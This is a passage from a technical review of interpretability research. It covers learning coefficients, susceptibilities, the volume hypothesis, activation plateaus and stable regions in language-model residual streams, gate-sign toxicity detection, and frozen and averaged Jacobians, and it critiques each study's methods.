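Too large a step size is harder to notice. In a bowl where P = nβh + γ, a step size of η makes the variance of the samples 1/(1 − ηP/4) times too large, and the walk diverges once ηP reaches 4. As a check, the estimate should stay the same when the step size is halved. Separate walks from w* should also agree, and two networks should rank in the same order for several values of γ.

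*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes using the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the loss to measure volume. The divergence measures how much the network's output probabilities change. The method doesn't need w* to be a minimum and requires only a few samples. It also seems closer to the original question, because two networks can have the same loss but give different answers to individual inputs.

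### How the average responds to a change in the data

The LLC is a single number for a whole network. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, look at one component at a time, such as an attention head, and ask how it responds when the data change slightly. They mix a fraction h of new data, such as computer code, into the original data. Let φ be the rise in loss, L(w) − L(w*), when only the weights of one head vary. The head's susceptibility is

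χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0,

where ⟨φ⟩ is the average over sampled weights. Baker and colleagues prove that this equals −Cov(φ, L′ − L), where L′ is the loss on the new data. We can therefore compute it from samples for the original data, without retraining or sampling again.

For example, suppose the head has one weight u, the original loss is ½au² and the new loss is ½bu². If u has variance v under the sampling distribution, the susceptibility is χ = −½a(b − a)v². It is negative if b > a, which means the new loss is more sensitive to u than the original loss is.

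The new data can also be a single token in its context. A negative value then suggests that the head helps to predict the token, which Baker and colleagues call expression. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token less likely, which they call suppression.

They applied this to a language model with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each. They computed the susceptibility of every head for 20,000 tokens from each of their data sets, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in the results.

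The largest component accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly uniform across heads and separated word endings from word starts and spaces. The next component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven. This circuit continues repeated sequences. For example, if "Art" followed "Prior" earlier in a text, the circuit predicts "Art" when "Prior" appears again.

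Earlier work had identified the same five heads by other methods, and Baker and colleagues found the same division in four separately trained models. If the signs in this component were random but not all equal, a given division of eight heads would have about a 1 in 127 chance of occurring, so the match in both layers is unlikely to be luck. A third component seemed related to closing brackets, though it matched known heads less clearly.

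The dominant component may come partly from how Baker and colleagues define the covariance. Their definition includes the average of φ, taken over samples in which only the head varies, multiplied by the average of the token's loss relative to the overall loss, taken over samples in which all the weights vary. Using different samples for the two averages adds a term that should be nearly the same for every head after standardising, if disturbing the whole network affects a token much more than disturbing one head does. The component could therefore describe how fragile each prediction is in the network as a whole. Repeating the analysis with both averages from the same samples would test this. The shared term can't explain the induction result, which depends on differences between heads.

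Baker and colleagues consider sampling quality their main limitation and say the effect of the SGLD settings is poorly understood. They used γ = 300 and nβ = 30, so directions in which the loss has a second derivative well below 10 hardly affect the results. Each head also needs its own samples, and analysing all 384 heads of a model with 1.4 billion weights at one point in training cost about $5,000.

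*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, and identified 510 interpretable clusters. About half of them matched features found by sparse autoencoders. The clusters remained coherent when the susceptibilities came from models with up to 1.4 billion weights. This suggests that they aren't peculiar to one small model and may reflect patterns in text as much as the workings of any particular network.

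### Counting weight settings at every error level

The LLC concerns the weights around one trained network. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) instead estimated how many of all possible weight settings give each training error. It used the Wang–Landau algorithm from the previous section, with weights in place of inputs. The networks had at most one hidden layer, and every weight was either −1 or 1, so the number of settings was finite.

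For random inputs labelled by another network, the density of states was a bell curve centred on an error of 50%. For handwritten 0s and 1s, it fell almost linearly on either side of the centre. When the inputs came from two well-separated clusters with means in opposite directions, the density peaked at the lowest and highest errors, so most weight settings classified nearly all the inputs correctly or nearly all of them wrongly. Mislabelling some inputs moved the peaks towards the centre.

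With digits, having more examples of one class also moved the peaks away from 50%. The effect appeared in the synthetic data only when the angle between the class means was below 90°, as it generally is for the digits. This is probably because, at such angles, most random weights put both classes on the same side of the boundary, so the error is close to one class's share of the examples.

This method describes every error level, including those that never occur during training. But a density of states over training error doesn't show how zero-error networks behave on new inputs.

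### The volume hypothesis

According to the volume hypothesis, most weight settings that fit the training data also generalise well. Gradient descent would then succeed mainly because good solutions take up more of the weight space, rather than because it favours them. Earlier tests gave conflicting results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 examples, and found that these networks generalised worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular dynamics with more data, and their results mostly supported the hypothesis.

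Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, examined training sets between these extremes. They estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy in three convolutional networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each −1 or 1. They used 30, 300 or 600 training images of digits or clothing, in ten classes. To sample the weights, they ran several random walks that covered overlapping ranges of accuracy and exchanged positions. The longest run took almost four weeks.

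The next table averages their results over the three networks and two data sets. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among weight settings with no training errors.

| Training images | Random | Gradient descent | SGD | Gap, random to gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31.1% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 26.8 points |
| 300 | 65.2% | 78.8% | 75.5% | 13.6 points |
| 600 | 71.0% | 81.7% | 79.5% | 10.7 points |

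Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows, which would reconcile the earlier results. The gap between random weights and SGD clearly narrowed from 30 to 300 images in every case, but from 300 to 600 it widened in three of the six.

The conclusion also depends on whether we measure gradient descent's advantage in percentage points or as a proportion of errors. Gradient descent made 39% fewer test errors than random weights with both 30 and 300 images, and 37% fewer with 600. The gap in percentage points shrank mostly because both methods made fewer errors. Random solutions do far better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, so I read these results as evidence that volume explains much of the generalisation, but not that gradient descent's bias towards certain solutions stops mattering. Pakman and colleagues caution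 that networks with binary weights differ from the usual ones with continuous weights.

### Why none of this measures slope or curvature

All of these methods describe how the loss or accuracy depends on the weights, not how the output depends on the input. Networks that compute very different functions of the input can have the same LLC. For example, take a network with a single adjustable weight, f(x) = w·g(x), where g is any fixed function that isn't zero on all the data. If the correct weight is 1 and the loss is the mean squared error, the loss is proportional to (w − 1)² and the LLC is 1/2, whether g is a straight line, the tent or a sawtooth with a thousand teeth.

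The same function can also have different LLCs. Suppose a network learns to output zero everywhere. If it computes wx, its loss is proportional to w² and the LLC is 1/2. If it computes w³x, its loss is proportional to w⁶ and the LLC is 1/6. At w = 0, both versions have zero slope and curvature in the input. This doesn't contradict the invariance result, because the inverse of the map from w to w³ isn't smooth at zero.

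A low LLC is not evidence that a network is smooth near an input. Susceptibilities have the same limitation, because they describe what happens when the mixture of data changes, not when one input moves.

There is a genuine connection between weights and slope in the first layer, because changing that layer's weights has the same effect on its pre-activations as moving the input. If s is the gradient of the output with respect to the first-layer pre-activations, then the gradient with respect to the input is W₁ᵀs, and the gradient with respect to W₁ has norm ‖s‖‖x‖. It follows that

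‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖∇_W₁ f‖/‖x‖.

If the output at x is insensitive to the first-layer weights, and these weights aren't too large, the slope at x must be small. So for a network that fits its data exactly under squared error, a sufficiently flat minimum of the loss guarantees small slopes at the training inputs.

However, the inequality depends on how steep the valley is, while the LLC depends only on the exponent. Multiplying the loss by 100 makes the valley steeper but leaves λ the same. When γ is large, though, the practical estimator gives about nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the loss's second derivatives, which does depend on steepness. An experiment could therefore find that estimated LLCs track the slope even though the theoretical LLC doesn't. The inequality also gives no information about curvature.

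Savarese and colleagues showed that, for networks with one input and one hidden layer, the smallest weight penalty needed to represent a function is at least the function's total curvature. So if we draw the weights other than biases from a Gaussian of variance s², the density of even the most likely weights for a function falls at least as fast as exp(−total curvature/s²). But this only limits the density at one point, and the number of weight settings around that point could still vary between functions.

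### Smooth changes and region boundaries

In *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to connect the number of weight settings to curvature more generally. They argue that smooth changes to a ReLU network's function are the ones many weight settings can produce, because these changes require little rearrangement of the region boundaries.

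The argument starts from the formula that expresses the Hessian as a sum of slope jumps over all faces. Zhang and colleagues divide the input space into N blocks with equal shares of the data. They define the boundary distribution as a record of how much the function bends in each block, in which directions and roughly where. The boundary cost of a change φ to the function is the smallest squared change in the boundary distribution that can produce φ.

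One way to produce φ is to add exactly the bending that φ itself contains. The cheapest way can't cost more than that, which gives an upper bound on the boundary cost. For one input spread evenly over an interval, and a φ that varies slowly within each block, the bound is proportional to

∫ φ″(x)² dx.

For a sine wave of fixed height, doubling the frequency multiplies this integral by 16.

The next step concerns what they call the parameter multiplicity, Ω. Suppose bending in different blocks varies randomly among the weight settings that compute nearly the same function. A smooth change then needs only small departures from typical bending, but a rough change needs many blocks to depart from it together, which is rare. Under their conditions, log Ω therefore falls slowly in directions with a low boundary cost and quickly in directions with a high one.

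The parts of this argument have very different support:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| All bending in a ReLU network is on region boundaries | Exact |
| The block record determines the change in the function, apart from an affine part | Assumed for finite blocks, exact in the limit of small ones |
| Smoothness bounds the boundary cost | Proved, given the previous claim |
| Boundary cost controls how fast log Ω falls | Proved for large N, given two statistical conditions |
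| Trained networks satisfy those conditions | Assumed |
| Training learns smooth changes faster | Follows only if one term of the theory, which favours this, prevails |

The result depends mainly on the two statistical conditions. The distribution of bending must vary smoothly, and its fluctuations must be nonzero and bounded in every direction. Zhang and colleagues expect both conditions to hold if the blocks depend only weakly on one another. But in a network with one hidden layer, each neuron bends the function along an entire hyperplane, which can pass through many blocks, so the bending in those blocks changes together.

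Strong dependence of this kind could make the result too loose to be useful. Let λ₋ and λ₊ be the smallest and largest variance of the bending over all directions. When the blocks capture all the relevant detail, the theory guarantees an ordering of two sine waves only if their frequencies differ by more than a factor of (λ₊/λ₋)^(1/4). If λ₊/λ₋ is 10,000, one frequency must be more than ten times the other.

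Zhang and colleagues define Ω as what remains of the long-run distribution of errors after dividing out the part that the simplest training dynamics explain. Ω therefore also depends on how often training visits each weight setting, so it isn't literally a count of settings. The theory assumes squared error, a particular kind of training noise and an optimiser whose settings stay fixed, which excludes Adam. The main argument is theoretical, and they propose testing it by comparing noisy with noise-free training.

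Even if all the assumptions hold, the result supports measuring curvature rather than counting regions. In the tent with 100 tiny neurons, each block of width 0.2 contains ten extra boundaries whose slope changes add up to zero. Adding these boundaries creates 100 more regions but barely changes the block record, so it carries almost no penalty.

A more direct test would be to train many networks of one architecture on the same data with different learning rates and batch sizes. For each network, one would estimate the LLC, measure the slope along lines between data points, and add up the jumps in slope. The comparison should include pairs of networks with similar test accuracy, because otherwise the LLC and curvature could be correlated merely because both vary with generalisation. Repeating the LLC estimates with several values of γ would show whether any relationship comes from the exponent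 or only from the steepness of the valley.

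## Describing local behaviour in language models

Most of the methods so far assume that the input can change by a small amount. A language model's input is a sequence of discrete tokens, which can't change this way. The model first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, and we can change these vectors slightly. But real text only supplies the embeddings in the model's vocabulary, as Golden points out, so a small neighbourhood of one embedding usually contains no other token's embedding. To predict the effect of replacing one token with another, we have to account for the full change from one embedding to the other.

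Smooth activation functions and attention also rule out exact linear regions. Replacing the smoothed ReLU in a SwiGLU layer with an exact ReLU wouldn't restore them. Each neuron would apply the ReLU to one linear map, w·x, called the gate, and multiply the result by another, v·x. When the gate is positive, the neuron would output (w·x)(v·x), which is quadratic in x.

Researchers therefore often study the residual stream instead of the text. They run the model on a prompt, replace the stream vector at one layer and token position with an altered one, and then run the remaining layers. The results depend on how they alter the vector.

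### Perturbations near real activations

The simplest way to sample points near an input is to add random noise of equal size to every coordinate. In a stream with 768 dimensions, only about 1/√768, or 3.6%, of the noise's length lies along any one fixed direction, so the noise may miss the directions the model responds to. Equal noise is also too small for the few coordinates that take much larger values and too large for the rest.

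Random vectors with the same covariance as real activations avoid the second problem, but they can still be unrealistic. If real activations form clusters at −1 and 1 along some axis, a Gaussian with the same mean and variance puts many samples near zero, where there are no real activations. When moving from one real activation towards another, at least both ends of the path are realistic.

The angle by which a perturbation turns an activation is usually a better measure of its size than the distance it moves the activation. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the activation turns the activation by 45° and makes it 41% longer, but the next layer's normalisation removes most of the extra length. Instead of adding a vector, we can also rotate the activation and keep its length constant.

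### Activation plateaus

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested how far an activation can move before the output changes. They ran GPT2-small on ten-token pieces of web text and perturbed the last position's vector after the first of the model's 12 layers. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and new output probabilities.

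Rotating real activations in random directions barely changed the divergence until about 40°, a distance of 0.68 times the activation's length. Starting from random vectors instead produced no such plateau.

Heimersheim and Mendel predicted from toy models of superposition that real activations would resist small perturbations. They reasoned that interference between features would build up over many layers unless the network suppressed it.

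Part of the flatness comes from using KL divergence. It is zero at the starting point and never negative, so in a smooth model it initially grows with the square of the angle. If this held up to 40°, the divergence at 10° would be a sixteenth of its final value. The curves for random vectors start flat for the same reason, so comparing against them controls for this. Heimersheim and Mendel also say that the effect appears in the plain distance between late-layer activations, which normally grows in proportion to the size of a small perturbation.

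It is less clear that the plateaus come from error correction in superposition. One reader objected that plateaus should appear in any model that predicts well and represents features linearly. Heimersheim replied that some error correction still seemed necessary, but acknowledged that the result may only reflect GPT-2 behaving strangely on vectors unlike its usual activations.

In a second experiment, Heimersheim and Mendel found that moving a real activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving it towards a random vector with matching covariance. They saw this as a sign that the model is especially sensitive to feature directions, since the difference between two real activations should consist of a limited number of features.

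This second result now looks doubtful. Daniel Lee (2024) noticed that both kinds of direction were differences, T − A, between a target T and the original activation A. Adding T − A to the activation partly erases A. If T and A are perpendicular and equally long, half of the squared length of T − A comes from removing A. Lee proposed a random baseline that doesn't use A, and Heimersheim later wrote that problems with the original baseline may explain much of the difference in results.

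In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) report that the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders do not look unusually disruptive compared with the improved baseline. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction had previously seemed to disturb the output far more than random noise did.

Plateaus may still be useful for testing whether an artificial activation is realistic. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes activations assembled from sparse autoencoder features. These did well in a test of sensitivity but had no plateaus like those around real activations, which suggests that combining such features is not enough to make an activation realistic.

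Later experiments used contrastive directions, such as from male to female or from Python to Haskell. In several models, including Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B, these directions changed the output much sooner than random directions or autoencoder features did. So direction seems to matter, even if the 2024 comparison exaggerated how much.

### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied what lies between two plateaus. They recorded vectors A and B at the last position of two prompts, after the first layer. They then ran the first prompt again, replacing A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final-layer activation moved from its original value. They used two OLMo models and three Qwen2 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights.

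One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "very" replaced by "in". In the smallest Qwen2 model, the output hardly moved except for a jump near the middle of the path. For a pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output moved at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the first pair lies in two different stable regions and the second pair in one. But they divided every distance by its value at α = 1, so the nearly straight curve shows only that there was no jump. We would need the original distances to tell how similar the outputs for "mist" and "dust" are.

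The pattern also appeared in 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts taken from English books. The typical curve was close to a straight line in untrained models, and its jump became sharper during training and was sharper in larger models. In Qwen2-1.5B, replacing the vector after the seventh layer instead gave a smoother curve that still had a clear jump. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

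They suggest that stable regions correspond to differences in meaning, but the evidence is weaker. A relative curve that rises from 0 to 1 has an average slope of 1. Pairs whose steepest slope was below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and pairs with slopes above 10 ended in different ones. Many of the low-slope pairs had nothing else in common, such as two unrelated passages that both ended in "the". After a single layer, the last position's vector probably still mostly represents its own token, so these regions may group tokens rather than meanings. Repeating the experiment in later layers, with prompts that share a last token but differ in meaning, would distinguish between these explanations.

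Two details of the method affect how we interpret the curves. First, the later layers can still attend to the rest of the first prompt, so even at α = 1 the model doesn't compute the second prompt's output unless the prompts differ only in their last token. Second, a straight path between two activations cuts towards the origin, which Black and colleagues largely avoided by using curved paths. The midpoint between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 29% shorter than either vector in any number of dimensions, although Janiak and colleagues expect most paths to stay close to a sphere because the space has so many dimensions.

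### Many small regions inside a large one

Janiak and colleagues compared stable regions with linear regions by counting the gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B whose sign differed between the two ends of a path. Hundreds or thousands of the layer's 4,864 gates differed, although the output usually jumped only once.

This shows that the path crosses many gate boundaries, but not where it crosses them. The last layer receives the output of all the layers before it. If that output jumps in the middle of the path, most of the last layer's gates may switch there too, leaving few of its boundaries in the flat stretches. A better test would count switches within the flat stretches, and in the early layers, whose inputs change more gradually. These counts would probably also be large. With random weights and no biases, two vectors 60° apart differ in a third of their gates, or about 1,600 in a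 single layer.

A simple example shows how one jump can contain many small pieces. The function

h(u) = 3u² − 2u³

leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are, moves numbers below 0.5 towards 0, and moves numbers above 0.5 towards 1. A single application takes 0.4 only to 0.35, but six applications take it to about 0.002. At u = 0.5, the slope of h is 1.5, so six applications have a slope of 1.5⁶, or about 11. A stack of layers that each sharpen a distinction slightly can therefore produce two plateaus with a steep step between them.

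Now suppose that ReLU neurons approximate each application of h with 20 straight pieces. The complete function then has more than 100 linear regions between 0 and 1, but still only two plateaus and one step. The linear regions depend on how the neurons approximate h, but the plateaus would remain if the activation functions were smooth. Real transformers may not work this way, but the example shows how one stable region can contain many linear regions.

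A model with stable regions resembles a piecewise function with a few large, nearly constant pieces. Unlike linear regions, stable regions have no exact edges, so where one ends depends on how large a change in the output we are willing to ignore.

### Gate signs and toxic text

Gate signs can be useful statistics even if they don't mark out flat pieces. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, used them to detect toxic text. For each token in each layer, they computed the share of gates that are positive and the distance to the nearest point where a gate changes sign, which is the smallest |w·x|/‖w‖ over all gates.

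They then reduced the values for a whole text to seven numbers per layer. The example in the table has three tokens, with positive shares of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03.

| Statistic over the tokens | Example |
|---|---|
| Average share of positive gates | 0.5 |
| Lowest share | 0.4 |
| Highest share | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation of the share | 0.1 |
| Smallest distance | 0.01 |
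| Average distance | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation of the distance | 0.01 |

Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers, so each text gets 224 numbers. Balestriero and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on these numbers without changing the language models. The next table gives the classifiers' AUC in percent.

| Test | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed data set, linear classifier, all layers | 99.2 | 98.5 |
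| Mixed data set, random forest, first three layers | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| Toxicity test with clean Wikipedia comments included, linear classifier | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| Wikipedia comments only, linear classifier, 10% of the training labels | 86.3 | 86.1 |

On the mixed data set, the best of six existing toxicity classifiers scored 82.1. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, took about 0.005 seconds per text because it needed only the first three layers.

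The comparison with existing classifiers favours the new method because it could learn from the mixed data set itself. The toxic examples were Wikipedia comments and documents into which Balestriero and colleagues had inserted a toxic sentence. They list clean Wikipedia comments among the non-toxic examples when describing the data set, but state in an appendix that they excluded these comments from toxicity evaluations. Including them gave the scores of about 90 and 88 in the third row.

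The same statistics identified a text's source among seven data sets with an average AUC above 98%, so part of the 99.2 may come from recognising the source. The statistics may also reflect length, since the smallest distance over all tokens tends to be lower in a longer text.

When all the comments come from Wikipedia, differences in source can't explain the results. A more flexible classifier using the Llama statistics scored 99.88 on the official test of a public competition with these comments, compared with 98.85 for the best competition entry. But 99.88 is surprisingly high for labels assigned by people, particularly as Balestriero and colleagues found wrong labels in the training set. The result needs an independent replication. Training the same classifier on averages of the ordinary activations would also help show whether signs and distances add anything.

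Dmitry Vaintrob suggests a different explanation. The Llama model had undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model further using people's judgements of its answers, partly to discourage toxic output. Vaintrob thinks RLHF is closer to memorising special cases than the original training is. He therefore expects the model's function to bend sharply where RLHF determines its behaviour, and to be smoother where the base model's behaviour prevails. The statistics would then roughly measure curvature, which separates the two kinds of behaviour. He predicts that a single measure of curvature would capture much of the same information, but he isn't sure that he has understood the experiment correctly.

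The Mistral results count against this explanation. Balestriero and colleagues included that model because it had not undergone RLHF, and it scored almost as well as Llama. They also tested all kinds of texts, not only those for which RLHF and the base model favour different outputs. None of the seven statistics measures a change in slope, so a connection with curvature would need separate evidence.

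A direct test would compare a base model with its RLHF version. The prompts should come from one source, have similar lengths, and include some that the two models answer differently and some that they answer the same way. For each prompt, the test would measure how much the output bends along paths towards other real activations, using the same step size in both models. If Vaintrob is right, RLHF should raise this curvature mainly on the prompts whose answers it changed, and the curvature alone should identify those prompts well. If the toxicity classifier works equally well on the base model's statistics, it is probably detecting properties of the text rather than traces of RLHF.

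### Freezing the gates and the attention

The toxicity statistics reduce a layer to a few numbers. Golden instead keeps the whole calculation for one input and writes it as a set of matrices. This works because many parts of a transformer multiply a vector by a factor that depends on the input. If we record the factor at the actual input x* and treat it as a constant, what remains is linear:

- **Normalisation.** Divide x by the value computed from x*, so that the divisor no longer changes with x.
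- **Gated layers.** Keep the smoothed ReLU's output from x*, and let only the other linear map vary.
- **Attention.** Keep the proportions from x*, and let only the vectors that they mix vary.

The frozen model has no biases, so its output is a sum with one matrix for each token's embedding:

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ.

Golden computes these matrices by automatic differentiation, treating the recorded factors as constants. In Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, the sum matched the actual output with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision.

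A linear map can match a function's output exactly at one input without matching it at nearby inputs. For f(x) = x², we can write the function as x · x and hold one factor fixed at 3, which gives the linear map 3x. This map gives exactly 9 at x = 3, but 9.3 at x = 3.1, where the true value is 9.61. The ordinary derivative at 3 is 6, which correctly predicts a rise of about 0.6 between those two inputs. But multiplying 6 by 3 gives 18, so the derivative needs an offset of −9 to reproduce the output at x = 3.

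The ordinary and frozen Jacobians also differ for normalisation. Doubling a vector leaves its normalised version unchanged, so the ordinary Jacobian gives zero for a movement along the vector. The frozen Jacobian gives the whole normalised vector for the same movement. The frozen matrices therefore describe how the output is put together once the gates and attention are fixed, but not how a different input would change the gates or redirect the attention.

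Reproducing one output is also a weak test by itself. For any input x* and output y*, the matrix y*x*ᵀ/‖x*‖² maps x* to y*, whatever the network computes in between. This matrix has rank one, so even a low rank doesn't prove much. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's own weights and because the same method works for individual layers.

Golden examined them with the singular value decomposition, which finds the input directions with the largest effect and the output directions they produce. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions dominated in every model. In Llama 3.2 3B, which predicted "most", the main output directions corresponded to words such as "most" and "one". Some input directions corresponded to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", but others had no clear connection to it. In the early layers, the directions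 did not correspond to recognisable words.

Golden also used a frozen matrix to steer the model. He computed it at an intermediate layer for a phrase about the Golden Gate, applied it to the embeddings of a new prompt, and mixed the result into that layer's activations. The models then mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in unlikely places, including the Grand Canyon. He presents these as pilot results. They show that the matrix carries information about the phrase, but the method's accuracy at the original input doesn't guarantee any particular effect on a new one.

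### Averaging Jacobians over contexts

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) average ordinary Jacobians over many inputs to find the words that an activation generally disposes a model to say. They argue that a Jacobian from one prompt mixes this general disposition with the activation's role in that prompt.

For each layer, they compute how a small change in the residual stream at one position affects the final layer at the same and all later positions. They average these Jacobians over positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix J̄ per layer. Multiplying it by W_U, the matrix that turns final activations into token scores, gives

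W_U J̄.

Each row of this product is a direction associated with one token in the vocabulary. The "J-space" is the set of weighted sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. It is therefore not a neighbourhood of any input, and its definition does not involve region boundaries.

An average Jacobian can differ greatly from the Jacobians it averages. If an activation raises a word's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though its effect isn't zero in any context. The tent's average slope between 0 and 2 is zero for the same reason.

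Stable regions suggest an opposite problem for single Jacobians. Suppose that, over an interval of length 1, an output rises steadily from 0 to 1 within a stretch covering 1% of the interval and stays flat elsewhere. At a random point, the slope is 0 with 99% probability and 100 otherwise. The average slope is 1, which equals the total rise. A Jacobian taken inside a plateau can therefore miss an effect that the average includes. But the average over contexts equals the change along a particular path only if the contexts sample that path evenly, and Gurnee and colleagues do not choose their prompts to do this.

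They checked their directions by making large changes instead of relying on the derivative. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the chosen item's direction for another item's. The new item was then among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

They then repeated the swap for the same concepts with vectors obtained from the model's activations, splitting each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. With changes of equal size, swapping the J-space part succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the remainder in 5%, although the J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance. This is good evidence that the averaged directions affect what the model reports, but it doesn't show that they predict the effect of a small change in one context.

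How well a mean Jacobian describes a model's local behaviour depends on how much Jacobians vary between contexts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a data set that could be used to measure this variation, with 768 individual Jacobians for each of four models, from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen3-14B. Each Jacobian maps the middle layer to the last layer, one token ahead, and the prompts, 96 in all, cover several human and programming languages. The analysis includes a plot of the individual Jacobians along their main directions of variation, with the mean Jacobian added. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first, so the mean is at the centre of such a plot however much the individual Jacobians differ.

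A more useful number comes from the identity

average of ‖J‖² = ‖J̄‖² + average of ‖J − J̄‖²,

where J is an individual Jacobian and the norm is the Frobenius norm. If the first term on the right is most of the total, the average is a fair description of a typical context. If 768 Jacobians of equal size had nothing in common, the norm of their mean would be only about 1/√768, or 3.6%, of the norm of each one. Computing this ratio separately for code, poetry and each language would show whether one average can stand for all of them.
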